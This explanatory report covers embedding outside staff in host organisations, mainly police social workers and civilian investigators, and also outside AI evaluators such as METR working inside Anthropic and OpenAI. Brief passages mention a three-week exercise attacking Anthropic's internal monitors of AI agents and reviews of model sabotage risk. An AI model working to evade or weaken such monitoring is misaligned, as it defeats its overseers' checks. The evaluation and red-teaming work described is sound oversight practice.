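# External safety staff inside host organisations: roles, access and referrals

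## What it means to place outside staff inside a host organisation

Embedding means placing people who answer to one organisation or profession inside another, where they work day to day. American police departments have embedded social workers since at least 1970. Regulators keep resident inspectors in nuclear plants and examiners in large banks, and in 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) developers began to admit outside evaluators. Embedded staff rely on the host for the rooms, records and people they work with, even when their job is to judge it.

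The police department in DeKalb, Illinois, houses a social worker and a social work team lead under a partnership with Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group. According to Shaw Local (2026), the city wants three full-time social workers, one for each shift, and officers and social workers train to answer calls together. A new social worker there can do very little until she has a desk in a building closed to the public, a way to learn which calls have come in, and officers who think to involve her when a call turns out to be about an illness or an eviction. On dangerous calls, she also needs an officer to go with her.

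In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hosted six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* that the company gave them hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. An evaluator cannot open a training log without these, and also needs engineers to explain what the log means, because some of what a company knows about its models is never written down.

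### Hosts, units and gatekeepers

The *host* is the organisation where the outside staff work. An *embedded unit* consists of staff who work inside a host but answer, at least in part, to another employer, profession or mandate. *Operational staff* are the host's own front-line workers, such as patrol officers or the engineers who train models.

The phrase "at least in part" is needed because the host pays many police social workers, whose tie to the outside is their profession. The Kentucky Judicial Commission on Mental Health's *Promoting Police Deflection Programs Utilizing the Use of Embedded Police Social Workers* explains that state law reserves the title of social worker for people with an accredited degree and a state licence, so a Kentucky police chief cannot give the title to an employee who lacks them. Some departments in the state give similar work to victim advocates or community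 resource coordinators, who may hold other credentials. Their only outside tie may be the grant that pays for the post. Federal Victims of Crime Act money, for example, covers only work with crime victims. Local governments often take over the funding later, which ends the restriction and leaves an unlicensed coordinator hard to distinguish from any other civilian employee.

A *referral* is the act of passing a case to the unit, and the *caseload* is the set of cases the unit is working on. The two don't always rise together. The police department in Bloomington, Indiana, hired its first social worker in March 2019, and officers there send most referrals after a call for service. In a 2021 newsletter of the COPS Office, the community policing arm of the US Department of Justice, the department's senior police social worker, Melissa Stone, reported 115 referrals in 2019, 265 in 2020 and 142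 in the first half of 2021. The monthly caseload ranged from six to 70, with an average of eight interactions per client. Referrals in 2020 averaged about 22 a month, so a caseload of 70 suggests that some people remained clients for months. A department can report rising referrals while its unit is too full to take them up, and a full caseload may come from the referrals of a few willing officers.

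A *gatekeeper* is a person whose decision determines whether a case, record or employee reaches the unit. A host organisation can have many gatekeepers, as Harvey Treger, a University of Illinois professor who directed some of the early police social work projects, learned. In Federal Probation (1980), he described a programme that was started through a department's juvenile officer and then failed for lack of support, because the officer could not commit the department without the approval of his chief and the backing of senior officers. Treger advised persuading the chief first, then following his guidance on approaching the supervisors, the city manager, the mayor and the council. This approach could still fail. One village president, who was attached to an existing programme, sent Treger's side into a council meeting without preparing the council, and the outcome was "literally a disaster".

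A police chief can approve an outside unit's presence in the department, but patrol officers still decide whether to call the unit about each case. Evaluators in AI companies face the same two levels of access. The commentator thezvi complained in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed to let assessors in but limits which employees they may talk to.

### What embedding adds to a visit, and what it costs

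An internal team may sit beside the outside staff and do much the same work, but it answers only to the host. The host sets the team's tasks, promotes its members and can dismiss them, and nobody outside the host expects to hear from them.

A visiting consultant brings outside skill to a defined job and then leaves. Police departments can buy help this way. Police1 describes contracts under which a mental health provider sends someone out with an officer and bills by the hour, as well as mobile crisis units that operate outside the police altogether. Most outside testing of AI models has also been done through visits of this kind. OpenAI divides its external testing into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts, and none of these requires the outsider to work inside the company. When METR evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked through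 an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. OpenAI supplied two versions of the model, its raw written reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

Some visits give outside staff more access. METR's list of publications includes a March 2026 exercise in which one staff member spent three weeks carrying out attacks to find weaknesses in Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. That person saw a good deal of the company from the inside, but only for a single task and a fixed period.

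Visiting inspectors, unlike consultants, usually have a legal right to enter. But they see the workplace only as it is on the day of the visit, and an experienced host knows how to prepare for that. According to UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic preferred to compare METR's placement with the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison holds for the daily presence but not for the legal footing, because the AI companies' arrangements are voluntary.

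Outside staff who stay inside a company learn about its models earlier than evaluators who visit just before a release. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that tests before release are not an adequate way to manage the risk. If a company is already using a model on its own systems, an evaluator who arrives shortly before the public launch has missed part of what she came to examine. Embedded staff also have more context. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the hope that embedded evaluators could follow a model through its development, investigate the decisions behind its behaviour, and find out whether a troubling incident was an isolated failure or evidence of a wider problem.

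The value of daily contact is harder to measure, though in police work it may be what matters most. Bloomington's social workers train officers on mental illness, join the crisis negotiation team during critical incidents and offer brief therapy to employees and their families. An officer who has had that kind of help presumably finds it easier to request it for a member of the public.

Outside staff depend on the host for a desk, a login and introductions, and it can be slow to provide any of them without giving a reason. If the host also pays them, their posts are vulnerable to cuts. Kiedrowski, Melchers and colleagues, in *La civilarisation des services de police au Canada*, found that civilians in police services have lower pay and lower status than sworn officers, and they cite literature suggesting that services prefer to cut civilians first. Evaluators whose salaries come from elsewhere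 avoid that pressure, but Tom's Guide notes that the AI companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. Sharing an office can also lead to *capture*, in which staff gradually adopt the interests or outlook of the host they are meant to check.

### Service units and assessment units

Embedded units do two different jobs. A *service unit* takes cases from the host, as police-based social workers do. An *assessment unit* examines the host itself, as resident inspectors do. An *embedded assessor* does this second job at an AI developer, evaluating its models or safeguards from within the company.

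A service unit takes on people who need help, so the operational staff can stop worrying about them. Hosts openly want this. Bloomington was short of officers and, according to Police1, chose to employ social workers in-house partly to free up officers' time. The Kentucky Judicial Commission on Mental Health promises departments fewer calls per officer and less repeated exposure to traumatic incidents. Both sources favour the programmes they describe, so their claims are weak evidence that the programmes relieve officers, but good evidence that police chiefs expect them to. That expectation is enough for hosts to let a unit in.

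Objections to a service unit often come from people outside the host who lose work or authority to it. Treger recalled an irate judge who went to a police station to lecture the juvenile officers against sending the project young people he thought belonged in his court. Treger added that some prosecutors had similar worries about their own discretion.

An assessment unit receives evidence from the organisation it assesses. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company shared three forms of nonpublic evidence: existing internal materials, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). Company staff spend time providing each of these, and the assessors do not reduce their workload in return. The evidence may also support a conclusion that embarrasses the company or delays a release.

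A host can still have reasons to cooperate with an assessment unit, but they are different. One is outside pressure. OpenAI linked its agreements with assessors to commitments it had made under a White House accord, which ITPro, in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, interpreted as the company yielding to political pressure after a summer of incidents with its AI agents. A host may also want outsiders to believe that its models are safe, and its own staff cannot provide that credibility. It may also learn about flaws it had missed, as when METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities during three weeks at Anthropic. These benefits go to the company as a whole, and mostly to its leadership, while the burden falls on the people whose work is being examined. That may be why Anthropic, according to UA.News, has told its employees that it encourages them to share information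 with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. A patrol officer needs less encouragement, at least in principle, to accept help with a distressed caller, because that help lightens the officer's own workload.

Poor cooperation is also easier to detect with a service unit than with an assessment unit. If officers stop calling a service unit, the referral count drops and anyone can ask why. An assessment unit that has received fifty documents has no similar count to show whether a fifty-first was withheld.

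The two differ in function, but a single unit can do both. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is one of OpenAI's outside assessors, yet ITPro reports that the primary audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, so much of that work is a service. Conversely, a social worker who rides along on calls sees how officers treat people, which makes her a possible witness whether she wants to be one or not. A department that sees her that way has less reason to ask for her help.

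### Earlier arrangements

Treger's projects began in March 1970, when the Jane Addams College of Social Work at the University of Illinois placed social workers and graduate students in suburban police departments near Chicago. According to Silic and Eby, in *Police Social Work Evolution and Implementation*, the Illinois Law Enforcement Commission and the cities of Wheaton and Niles paid for the first project. The aim was to keep people who had committed non-violent misdemeanours out of the criminal justice system. Treger (1981), in *Police – Social Work Cooperation*, listed the workers' location in the station and their round-the-clock availability among the model's distinctive features. In Maywood, a suburb with large working-class and minority populations, the staff saw most people at home, because many of them distrusted government and some had no transport or childcare.

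Early assessments were favourable. Treger (1972), in *Breakthrough in Preventive Corrections*, concluded that the social worker offered a workable alternative to court and relieved overloaded police agencies, and Michaels and Treger (1975), in *Social Work in Police Departments*, reported that Illinois made the arrangement permanent after the trial period. Treger was assessing projects he had designed himself, so the state's decision to keep the arrangement is stronger evidence than his favourable conclusion. Burnett, Carr and colleagues (1976), in *Police and Social Workers in a Community Outreach Program*, described a variant in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, in which teams of one officer and one social worker counselled people at home or in the station immediately after a police referral.

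When the model reached Hanover, West Germany, in August 1979, the social workers' own professional association boycotted the programme because it feared that the police would co-opt them. Treger attributed the boycott to a failure to involve local agencies in the planning. He also noticed that it drew the social workers closer to the police, who knew what it was like to be unpopular. The boycott therefore moved the social workers some way towards the co-optation the association had feared.

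In Britain, Kiedrowski and colleagues write, the Metropolitan Police created four civilian clerical posts when it was founded in 1829. They add that in 1922 a government committee on spending found 260 uniformed officers doing clerical work and urged a "substantial saving" by using civilians instead. The committee said civilians could also replace police drivers, messengers, grooms and storekeepers. Loveday writes in *Civilian Staff in the Police Force* that civilian staffing did not expand significantly until the 1970s, and that a deliberate programme followed in the 1980s despite police opposition. In 2002 England and Wales added uniformed community support officers without full police powers.

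Most of these civilians were ordinary employees of the host and did not form an embedded unit. Their history is still relevant to embedding because the argument for hiring them was the same one police chiefs now make for social workers, that civilians free officers for police work. Kiedrowski and colleagues cite British research from 1994 that found no evidence that the freed officers moved to operational duties, and found that demand for sworn officers grew along with the civilian staff. Loveday also asks who is formally responsible for deciding which posts civilians may hold, a question that remained after the programme ended.

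American police social work has grown again in recent years. At least 18 Kentucky departments ran general programmes in 2025, the oldest dating from 2016. Research has not kept up, and Ban and Riordan (2023) observe in *Re-Envisioning Public Safety Through an Embedded Police Social Worker (PSW) Model* that it lags on the basic question of what the social worker's role should be.

Outside assessment of AI models has a much shorter history. METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and took its present name in December 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team had access to several versions of the model, but it could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks) and never had the final version. It also tested Anthropic's Claude. METR later asked people not to call any of this work an audit. It had worked under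 non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and the companies had not formally committed to considering the results in their release decisions. METR called the work informal pilots, or research collaborations. By November 2026, both companies had signed agreements to let outside assessors, including METR, work with their internal systems and staff.

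## Role disputes and resistance among police officers

Giving a social worker a desk in a police station does not settle what she may do there. The *role boundary* separates what an embedded unit may do or decide from what the host's own staff may do or decide. It matters most in *co-response*, where a police officer and a civilian clinician or social worker attend a call together, because both have to deal with the same person within minutes.

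### Ambiguity and conflict

*Role ambiguity* means that workers do not know their responsibilities, how others expect them to behave or what counts as success. *Role conflict* means that the demands on them are incompatible. *Role Stress*, by the workforce research centre QIC-WD, traces both definitions to Rizzo, House and Lirtzman, who surveyed managers in 1970 and found that answers about ambiguity and answers about conflict formed separate, independent factors.

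A social worker who arrives at a house and finds an officer already talking to the resident may not know whether to take over. One line in a policy could settle this. But her clinical supervisor may expect her to stay until the resident has an appointment, while the patrol sergeant wants the officer who is protecting her to return to patrol within twenty minutes. Writing both instructions down more clearly would make the conflict more obvious without resolving it.

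Role ambiguity and role conflict often occur together. Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, pooled results from 96 articles on many kinds of work and found a correlation of 0.42 between the two, after correcting for measurement error and similar distortions. People who reported either problem also tended to report lower job satisfaction, more tension and a stronger wish to leave, but neither problem was closely related to how other people rated their performance. Most of the studies collected data at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the role problems came first, but they suggest that a unit could lose its staff to role disputes before anyone notices a decline in the work.

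Indianapolis had both role disputes and resistance from police officers when it piloted its Mobile Crisis Assistance Team in one police district from August to December 2017. Each of the four units had a police officer, a paramedic and a mental health clinician from a local health provider, and they covered the district day and night in 12-hour shifts. For *Barriers and facilitators to implementing an urban co-responding police-mental health team* (2018), Bailey, Paquet and colleagues held two focus groups with all 12 team members and interviewed nine managers, officials and others involved in the programme. They reported a theme only if three researchers had found it independently and at least four people from two agencies had raised it.

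Team members complained that they did not know which calls to attend, and that each unit had worked out its own answer. The leaders could have ended this ambiguity at any time, but they left it in place on purpose because they wanted the teams to use their judgement. One leader argued that officers who can get into trouble for breaking a rule will avoid situations where it applies.

Officers on the teams and their leaders disagreed over uniforms, though each side understood the other's position. The officers wanted to look like police, and one reported being mistaken for animal control and for a mall cop. The leaders wanted to keep the more neutral uniform because they thought people would talk more freely about drugs or illness to someone who did not look like a police officer. One officer said the uniform could be the deciding factor in whether to stay on the team.

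Bailey and colleagues interviewed every front-line member of the programme, but during its first four months, so they describe a programme that was still starting up. They did not interview the patrol officers, firefighters and ambulance crews outside the programme, so those groups' attitudes appear only in complaints from people who had to work with them.

### Competition for tasks

The sociologist Andrew Abbott thought that professions depend on control of their work, and that competition between professions for this control largely determines their history. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, Abbott (1986) studied old complaints about unqualified people doing legal work and found that American lawyers competed mainly with corporations, while English lawyers competed mainly with the state. One profession may take work from another, as happened between psychotherapists and clergy, or the two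 may negotiate a division, as lawyers and accountants did. Both examples come from a review of Abbott's later book, *The system of professions*.

Abbott reserved the word "profession" for occupations that use abstract knowledge to claim new kinds of problem. A licensed social worker can do this by describing a shouting match in a car park as untreated psychosis, and therefore as a case for her. The patrol officer's claim to the same call rests on legal authority and on having arrived first. However, many officers do not want to keep such calls, and their chiefs hire social workers partly to take them over. If Abbott is right, disputes should be worse over work that officers value, such as solving crimes.

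Rice (2019), in *Junior partners or equal partners?*, studied the civilian investigators whom the Police Reform Act 2002 allowed forces in England and Wales to employ alongside detectives. Most are ordinary police employees rather than external staff, but their case shows how a role boundary can change over a decade. Between 2013 and 2015 Rice carried out 36 interviews and 61.5 hours of observation in two English forces, and surveyed all 43 forces in England and Wales, of which 14 replied.

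Both forces had hired the civilian investigators as support staff. By the time Rice observed them, many ran their own cases and interviewed suspects and vulnerable witnesses, and one was standing in as a sergeant and supervising staff who included some detectives. Detectives had lost some work, including shoplifting and fuel theft cases, and some officers worried that the department was losing skills. Most officers still valued the investigators. One sergeant described an investigator who could name a local shoplifter after watching camera footage for half a minute. About three-quarters of Rice's interviewees were civilian investigators, who had reason to describe themselves as the detectives' equals, but Rice's observations and the officers' own remarks largely support that description.

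The forces did not change the civilian investigators' formal position to match. Even on the highest pay band, investigators could earn on average 38 percent less than detectives, and they could not sit the examination that leads to detective rank. Elsewhere, detectives had kept them out. A senior officer in one force predicted in the survey that the detectives' department would resist civilian investigators "at all costs". Where forces kept the two groups apart, the civilians mostly handled minor crime.

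### Where the boundary is in dispute

Several services may respond to the same address, and someone has to be in command. In Indianapolis, the team's police officer generally handled security, the clinician assessed the person's mental health and arranged treatment, and the paramedic dealt with medical problems and drug use, though the leaders kept these roles fluid. This division did not settle whether a patrol officer who arrived first should hand over to the team's officer. It also did not resolve tensions with other services. Firefighters told team members that nobody else did things this way, and one member thought ambulance crews expected the team to do their legwork.

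The officer who decides whether a scene is safe also decides whether the social worker can enter. In Fayetteville, Arkansas, the police department's crisis team could attend calls only after patrol officers had declared the scene safe (Stauss, Plassmeyer and colleagues, 2023, *Embedding Social Work into a Police Department in the South*). The police chief of Greensboro, North Carolina, told the local newspaper TCB in 2023 that an officer who sees no safety issue sometimes stays in the car while the counsellor works. Greensboro has also begun to send pairs of counsellors to some low-risk calls without police. The response team's staff and officers decide which calls qualify, according to Rhino Times, another local outlet, and must do so before anyone has seen the scene.

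If an officer lets a social worker into a scene too early, she may get hurt and he will be held responsible. If he keeps her waiting outside longer than necessary, probably nobody will write a report. Even officers who like the programme are therefore likely to be too cautious about letting her in.

People disagree about how far differences in legal powers should decide which work civilians can do. A chief officer in England and Wales can give civilian investigators powers such as searching premises and seizing property, and Rice notes that 23 forces had civilians with such powers by March 2017. One investigator had often been the police contact for murder victims' families and asked for formal training in the role. The senior detective on the case agreed at once, but national police leaders refused because a relative might turn out to be a suspect and a civilian could not make the arrest.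 The investigator replied that a witness might say something incriminating in any interview, that civilians already conducted interviews, and that a colleague could make the arrest. The investigator had the better argument, since the forces already accepted the same risk in interviews.

Confidentiality causes another kind of dispute. The Indianapolis leaders wanted a neutral uniform so that people would talk about their drug use, yet one of the three people listening was a police officer. A clinician owes her client confidentiality, with exceptions for serious danger that vary by state, but an officer who hears the client admit drug use has no such duty. He can avoid the problem by stepping out of earshot, but then he is less able to protect her. The team also had to decide what members could read on each other's laptops. The officer could look up a person's police record, the clinician could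 check whether the person was already a patient, and members shared what they found within legal limits. Telling an officer that someone has a treatment team helps him plan his approach. The diagnosis may help him too, but the clinician has to be able to justify sharing it.

A mixed team also has more than one line manager. In Indianapolis, a police executive officer supervised the officers, a liaison director at the ambulance service supervised the paramedics, and a clinical supervisor at the health provider supervised the clinicians. All three oversaw the programme day to day. The three people in a van could therefore receive three sets of instructions, and anyone who followed their own manager might hold up the other two.

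Over time a unit may also drift into ordinary police work. Rice found this among the civilian investigators, and cites earlier research on uniformed community support officers who ended up helping with drugs raids. On a short-staffed shift, officers may well ask a social worker in the station to take a statement or watch a door. Each favour is small and helps her get along with the officers. But the favours take time from her own cases, and clients who see her doing police jobs have less reason to trust her. Fayetteville tried to prevent this from the start by giving its crisis team plain clothes and unmarked cars, and by having the team avoid arrests and citations as far as possible.

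### What officers object to

Officers' objections are easiest to see in Fayetteville, where researchers asked about them in spring 2021, before the social worker had gone out on live calls. She was then a student intern who followed up cases after the event. Stauss and colleagues analysed 164 survey responses, 119 from sworn officers and 45 from civilian staff. Respondents rated statements from 1 (definitely agree) to 5 (definitely disagree). They agreed most that a social worker would improve relations between police and community, with an average of 2.15, and agreed less that she would improve the response to calls (2.56). They leaned slightly towards agreeing that the police would face a greater burden to solve all the community's problems (2.86), and they doubted that a social worker would reduce crime (3.31).

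Answers to every statement ranged from 1 to 5, so some staff strongly favoured the idea and others strongly opposed it, which the averages do not show. The department's managers sent out the survey and required everyone to complete it, which gave good coverage but may have made critics less candid. The figures also combine officers with civilian staff, who would not go out on calls with the social worker.

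Safety was the most persistent worry. In the 13 interviews that followed in the summer, five of them with sworn officers, one officer said he would be responsible if anything happened to the social worker. A survey respondent thought a disturbed person might react worse to a civilian who had no authority or means of protection. The worry is reasonable, because officers know how fast a calm conversation can turn violent, and protecting a social worker takes attention away from the person in distress. The survey could not show how often social workers are harmed on such calls, because Fayetteville had not yet sent any out. Some of the fear also came from unfamiliarity with social work. Officers were alarmed at the idea of home visits until a colleague explained that social work interns regularly make them alone for other agencies.

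Officers also complain about workload, even though chiefs promote these programmes as a way to relieve them. An officer who has to secure a scene, wait for the unit and stay to protect it may spend longer on the call. Any relief comes later, if the visit prevents another call, and a different officer might have taken that call anyway. One Fayetteville officer called the new arrangement a strain on the patrol side. Others saw the social worker as one more person to look after during a stressful call.

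Officers may also doubt that the unit will be available or will help. Fayetteville's intern had a full course load and could work no more than 24 hours a week, and by August 2021 the programme had reached fewer than half of the people referred to it. Greensboro generally runs its clinician-only service on weekdays from six in the morning until midnight. In Indianapolis, one person involved in the programme said the city had wrongly assumed there were places to take people, and a team member complained that people left hospital with a pamphlet and no services. An officer who has called the unit twice and then met the same man on the same corner a week later has reason to doubt that calling helps.

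Some objections faded as the Fayetteville programme grew. *We Need to Not Fear You* (Plassmeyer, Gute and Stauss, 2024) compared interviews and surveys from 2021 with a second round in 2023, when the department had moved from a single intern towards full-time teams of officers and social workers. Staff had become more optimistic about working with social workers, but their pessimism about possible changes to police authority and autonomy did not change significantly. Officers said the teams had reduced their workload and the number of people they met every week or even every day, according to the University of Arkansas article *Fayetteville Police Positive About Partnership With Social Workers*.

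The pattern suggests that experience answered officers' practical doubts but did not change their concerns about control. That fits Abbott's view, because an officer can find a social worker useful and still worry that she will take decisions away from him. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one department with no comparison, and a change that is not statistically significant may still have happened. Plassmeyer and Stauss helped launch the programme, and Gute later worked for the police department. These ties give them a reason to look for success, which makes the finding about authority and autonomy more believable than the finding about optimism.

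### How resistance reduces access

Open refusal is rare in these accounts. Fayetteville's chief recalled an early fear that social workers would replace the police, but nobody there described an officer refusing to work with them. Abbott noticed that a profession can lose work without any visible fight. In the 1890s, merchants in the City of London took their disputes to arbitrators, and he found little sign that lawyers attacked the arbitrators for it. A social worker can lose work in much the same way when an officer never calls the unit.

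The simplest form of resistance is not calling, which means the unit never learns that there was a case. This can reinforce itself, because a social worker who gets few calls has little to show for her time, which confirms the officers' belief that she is no use. But officers may also have innocent reasons for not calling. One Indianapolis leader admitted that some officers did not know the teams were out there. Others may have known but kept away because of the ridicule, since team officers reported hearing that they were jokes and no longer real police. These three causes need different responses, and a low number of calls is not enough to tell them apart.

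The unit can be left out of briefings without anyone deciding to exclude it. Shifts change at hours that suit patrol, and nobody thinks to tell the social worker when the briefing time changes. She then doesn't hear which address had three calls overnight, so she cannot offer to visit it, and officers forget that she is there. In Fayetteville, the organisers went to roll-call briefings to explain the programme, which suggests that they saw how important it was to attend in person.

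If officers withhold records, the unit can still attend a call, but with less information. Without the address history, a clinician does not know that there was a knife at the address last month, and without the incident report, she may not have a phone number for the follow-up. Officers can also refuse transport. A social worker without a vehicle can see only the people officers drive her to, and a client who agrees to go to a clinic may change his mind while she looks for a lift. An officer who refuses to share records or provide transport can usually give a respectable reason, such as privacy rules or a busy shift.

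Bailey and colleagues recorded no cases of police refusing to give the Indianapolis teams records or rides, and the teams' design may explain why. Each team had its own van, and each member had a laptop with access to their own agency's information. The teams also listened to the police and ambulance radio channels and sent themselves to 63 percent of the calls they attended. A patrol officer who disliked the team could mock it but could do little to keep it away from a call. A social worker working alone at a desk lacks this independence, but each team requires the department to take an officer off ordinary patrol.

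Some resistance comes from above the front line and looks like an administrative decision. When civilian investigators' managers applied for specialist training on their behalf, senior levels often refused. Rice treats the refusals of family liaison training as a sign that the police were reluctant to admit that civilians could do a prestigious job. The investigators kept doing the work without the qualification, so anyone who later wanted them off a case could point to their lack of training.

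### Remedies and the evidence for them

Jackson and Schuler's figures suggest roughly which remedies might help with ambiguity and which with conflict. A negative figure means that workers who reported more of the feature reported less ambiguity or conflict.

| Feature of the workplace | Correlation with role ambiguity | Correlation with role conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rules and procedures | −0.49 | −0.11 |
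| Feedback from other people | −0.58 | −0.31 |
| Participation in decisions | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| Considerate leaders | −0.44 | −0.42 |

These correlations cover many occupations and do not measure the effect of changing anything. Results also varied considerably between samples, especially for formal rules, whose weak link with conflict could easily be zero.

Written agreements may reduce ambiguity. Indianapolis team members asked for a clear mission statement, and Bailey and colleagues recommend more formal procedures as a programme matures. The support for formality rests on participants' opinion, as does the leaders' fear that strict rules would put officers off. Fayetteville began with a liability release, a code of conduct and an agreement between the department and the university, but nobody has measured the effect of those documents. Abbott notes that the lawyers' national association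 signed agreements with bodies representing accountants, estate agents, insurance agents and others, but he left these largely out of his analysis because practitioners appeared to ignore them. An agreement between a police chief and a hospital could be ignored in the same way if no patrol officer has read it.

The argument for shared offices is that contact improves relations between officers and civilians. *Integration of Police Officers and Civilian Staff* (Highmore, 1993) used questionnaires and interviews in three English forces and found that personal relations were generally good, but that an "us and them" outlook got in the way of working together. It also found that officers and civilians who had more contact tended to have better relations, though this may be partly because people who get on find reasons to meet. In Fayetteville, both sides believed it had helped to keep the intern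 mainly in the office at first, so that officers could get used to the role before anyone had to protect the intern on a call.

Joint training has enthusiastic support in these studies but no measured effect. The Indianapolis teams trained together for about 320 hours over seven weeks, and members said it had brought them together. One clinician noticed a paramedic adopting a clinician's manner with patients. Some members thought that choosing their own teammates had mattered as much as the training. The officers and firefighters who later mocked or misunderstood the teams had not taken part in it. In one American jail diversion study covered by the scoping review *Mental health and routine police work*, officers asked for more training and for better communication with the people running the programme. An hour of training at roll call for every patrol officer might improve access more than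 another week of training for the unit, though no one has tested this.

The evidence for supportive supervisors is somewhat better. Considerate leadership is the only feature in the table linked almost equally to conflict and ambiguity, perhaps because a supervisor can decide between incompatible demands when a written rule cannot. Fayetteville officers said that their chief's strong support had helped the programme succeed, and the organisers had informal one-to-one conversations with sworn and civilian leaders. Both points are opinion. In Indianapolis, the mayor's office and the agency chiefs backed the teams, but the teams' colleagues still called them jokes. In Rice's forces, unit managers wanted to train their civilians, but senior officers would not allow it.

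Feedback has the strongest link with lower ambiguity in Jackson and Schuler's figures, but they studied what workers hear about their own work. Telling an officer what happened to someone he referred is different, and its effect is unmeasured, though it takes little effort and could plausibly help. An Indianapolis participant valued clinicians' ability to check the next day whether a patient's treatment team had followed up. Patrol officers normally can't check this, so they mostly see the people for whom referral failed, because those are the people they meet again. If the client agrees or the law allows it, the social worker can tell the officer that she has made contact or that the person is on a waiting list, without giving clinical details.

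### A division of tasks for one call

Suppose a mother calls the emergency number because her adult son has stopped taking his medication and is shouting and breaking things. She does not think he has a weapon. Dispatch sends a patrol officer and the department's social worker, who has her own car and radio. The division of roles below combines Fayetteville's rule that patrol declares the scene safe with Indianapolis's practice of letting the unit send itself to calls. The rest is one reasonable way to settle the disputes, and state law may require changes.

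| Decision | Who decides | What the other person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the social worker attends | The dispatcher, or the social worker if she hears the call on the radio | The officer can ask for her but cannot cancel her without telling a supervisor why |
| Whether it is safe to go in | The patrol officer | The social worker can refuse to enter but cannot overrule a decision to wait |
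| Who leads the conversation | The social worker, once the officer has declared the scene safe | The officer stays in sight, and out of earshot if he judges that safe |
| When to pull back | Either of them, at once and without discussion | The other complies and argues about it later |
| Search, force and arrest | The officer | The social worker can suggest an alternative before he acts, if there is time |
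| What help to offer the son | The social worker | The officer can pass on what he knows of earlier calls |
| Detention for a psychiatric examination | Whoever state law authorises | The other gives an opinion, and both record their reasons |
| Transport | The officer if the son is in custody; otherwise the social worker arranges it with the son | The officer can insist on driving if he sees a risk |
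| What goes into the police report | The officer, from what he saw and heard himself | The social worker keeps separate clinical notes and discloses from them only as the law allows |
| When the officer can leave | The officer, after asking the social worker whether she is finished | She can leave with him or ask his sergeant for more time |
| Follow-up and closing the case | The social worker and her clinical supervisor | The officer hears whether she made contact |
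| A disagreement that outlasts the call | The patrol sergeant and the clinical supervisor together, with the chief deciding if they cannot agree | Both workers give their account, and the chief cannot order a breach of clinical confidentiality |

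## How cases reach a unit embedded in the police

A social worker in a police station depends on other people to tell her about most of the cases she could help with. Suppose a patrol officer stops a homeless man who has stolen food from a shop and admits to using heroin. For the case to reach her, it must be eligible under the unit's rules on offences, needs and criminal history. The officer must recognise that it is, which he may not do if he last heard about the unit at a training day two years ago. He must then refer the man instead of simply charging him or letting him go, and the man must agree. Finally, someone from the unit must contact the man, which is difficult if he has no phone and has moved on.

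### From incident to caseload

The number of people the unit reaches is a product of these steps:

cases reached = eligible incidents × share recognised × share of those referred × share consenting × share contacted

Each share is a fraction of the cases left after the previous step. The formula counts every incident as a different person, so it overstates the number of people when officers meet the same person repeatedly.

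The figures in this table are invented. They follow 1,000 eligible incidents in one department over a year.

| Step | Officers choose whom to refer | Three frequent referrers leave | The computer refers automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Referrals | 300 (60% recognised, 50% of those referred) | 255 | 900 (90%) |
| People who consent | 210 (70%) | about 179 (70%) | 360 (40%) |
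| People reached | 168 (80%) | about 143 (80%) | 216 (60%) |

When officers choose which cases to refer, the social worker can reach at most 300 people, whatever she does after the referral, because she never hears about the other 700.

In the middle column, ten officers made half of the referrals, 15 each. When three of them transfer and their replacements refer nobody, the unit loses 45 referrals and reaches about 25 fewer people, even though the need and the remaining officers' views of social workers have not changed.

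Automatic referral triples the number of names but not the number of people reached, because fewer people consent when nobody has spoken to them about it at the time, and some phone numbers in police records no longer work. The unit can expect 216 clients from 900 referrals, not the 504 a planner would predict by assuming that 70 percent still consent and 80 percent of those can still be reached. If the unit has room for 180, the other 36 must wait or go without. The unit then takes only 12 more people than it would under officer discretion, and staff must work through all 900 referrals to do so. However, the unit can now choose which 180 people to take according to need.

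### What happens when officers decide

The best counts of cases that officers passed over come from Law Enforcement Assisted Diversion (LEAD), which began in Seattle in 2011. Officers in LEAD programmes can send people suspected of low-level offences to case managers instead of court. The case managers usually work for a charity or health provider outside the station, so LEAD is not strictly an embedded unit, but it too relies on officers to decide whom to refer. Its rules specify which charges qualify, so researchers can compare the people whom officers diverted with those who were eligible but not diverted.

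Albany, New York, started its programme in 2016. Officers may divert someone for a wide range of nonviolent offences if they judge that addiction, mental illness, homelessness or poverty underlies the behaviour. Worden and McLean (2018), in *Discretion and Diversion in Albany’s Lead Program*, analysed eligible incidents from the first year and interviewed officers. They found that officers diverted few people, and that those people had generally not been in much trouble before. Officers had mixed views of the programme, and those views affected whom they diverted.

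Vose-O'Neal (2026), in *Who gets in?*, counted 289 diversions out of 2,726 eligible incidents from 2016 to 2021, or about 11 percent. Officers with fewer years of service and fewer arrests were more likely to refer people. This is a problem for the programme because the officers who make the most arrests presumably meet the most candidates for diversion.

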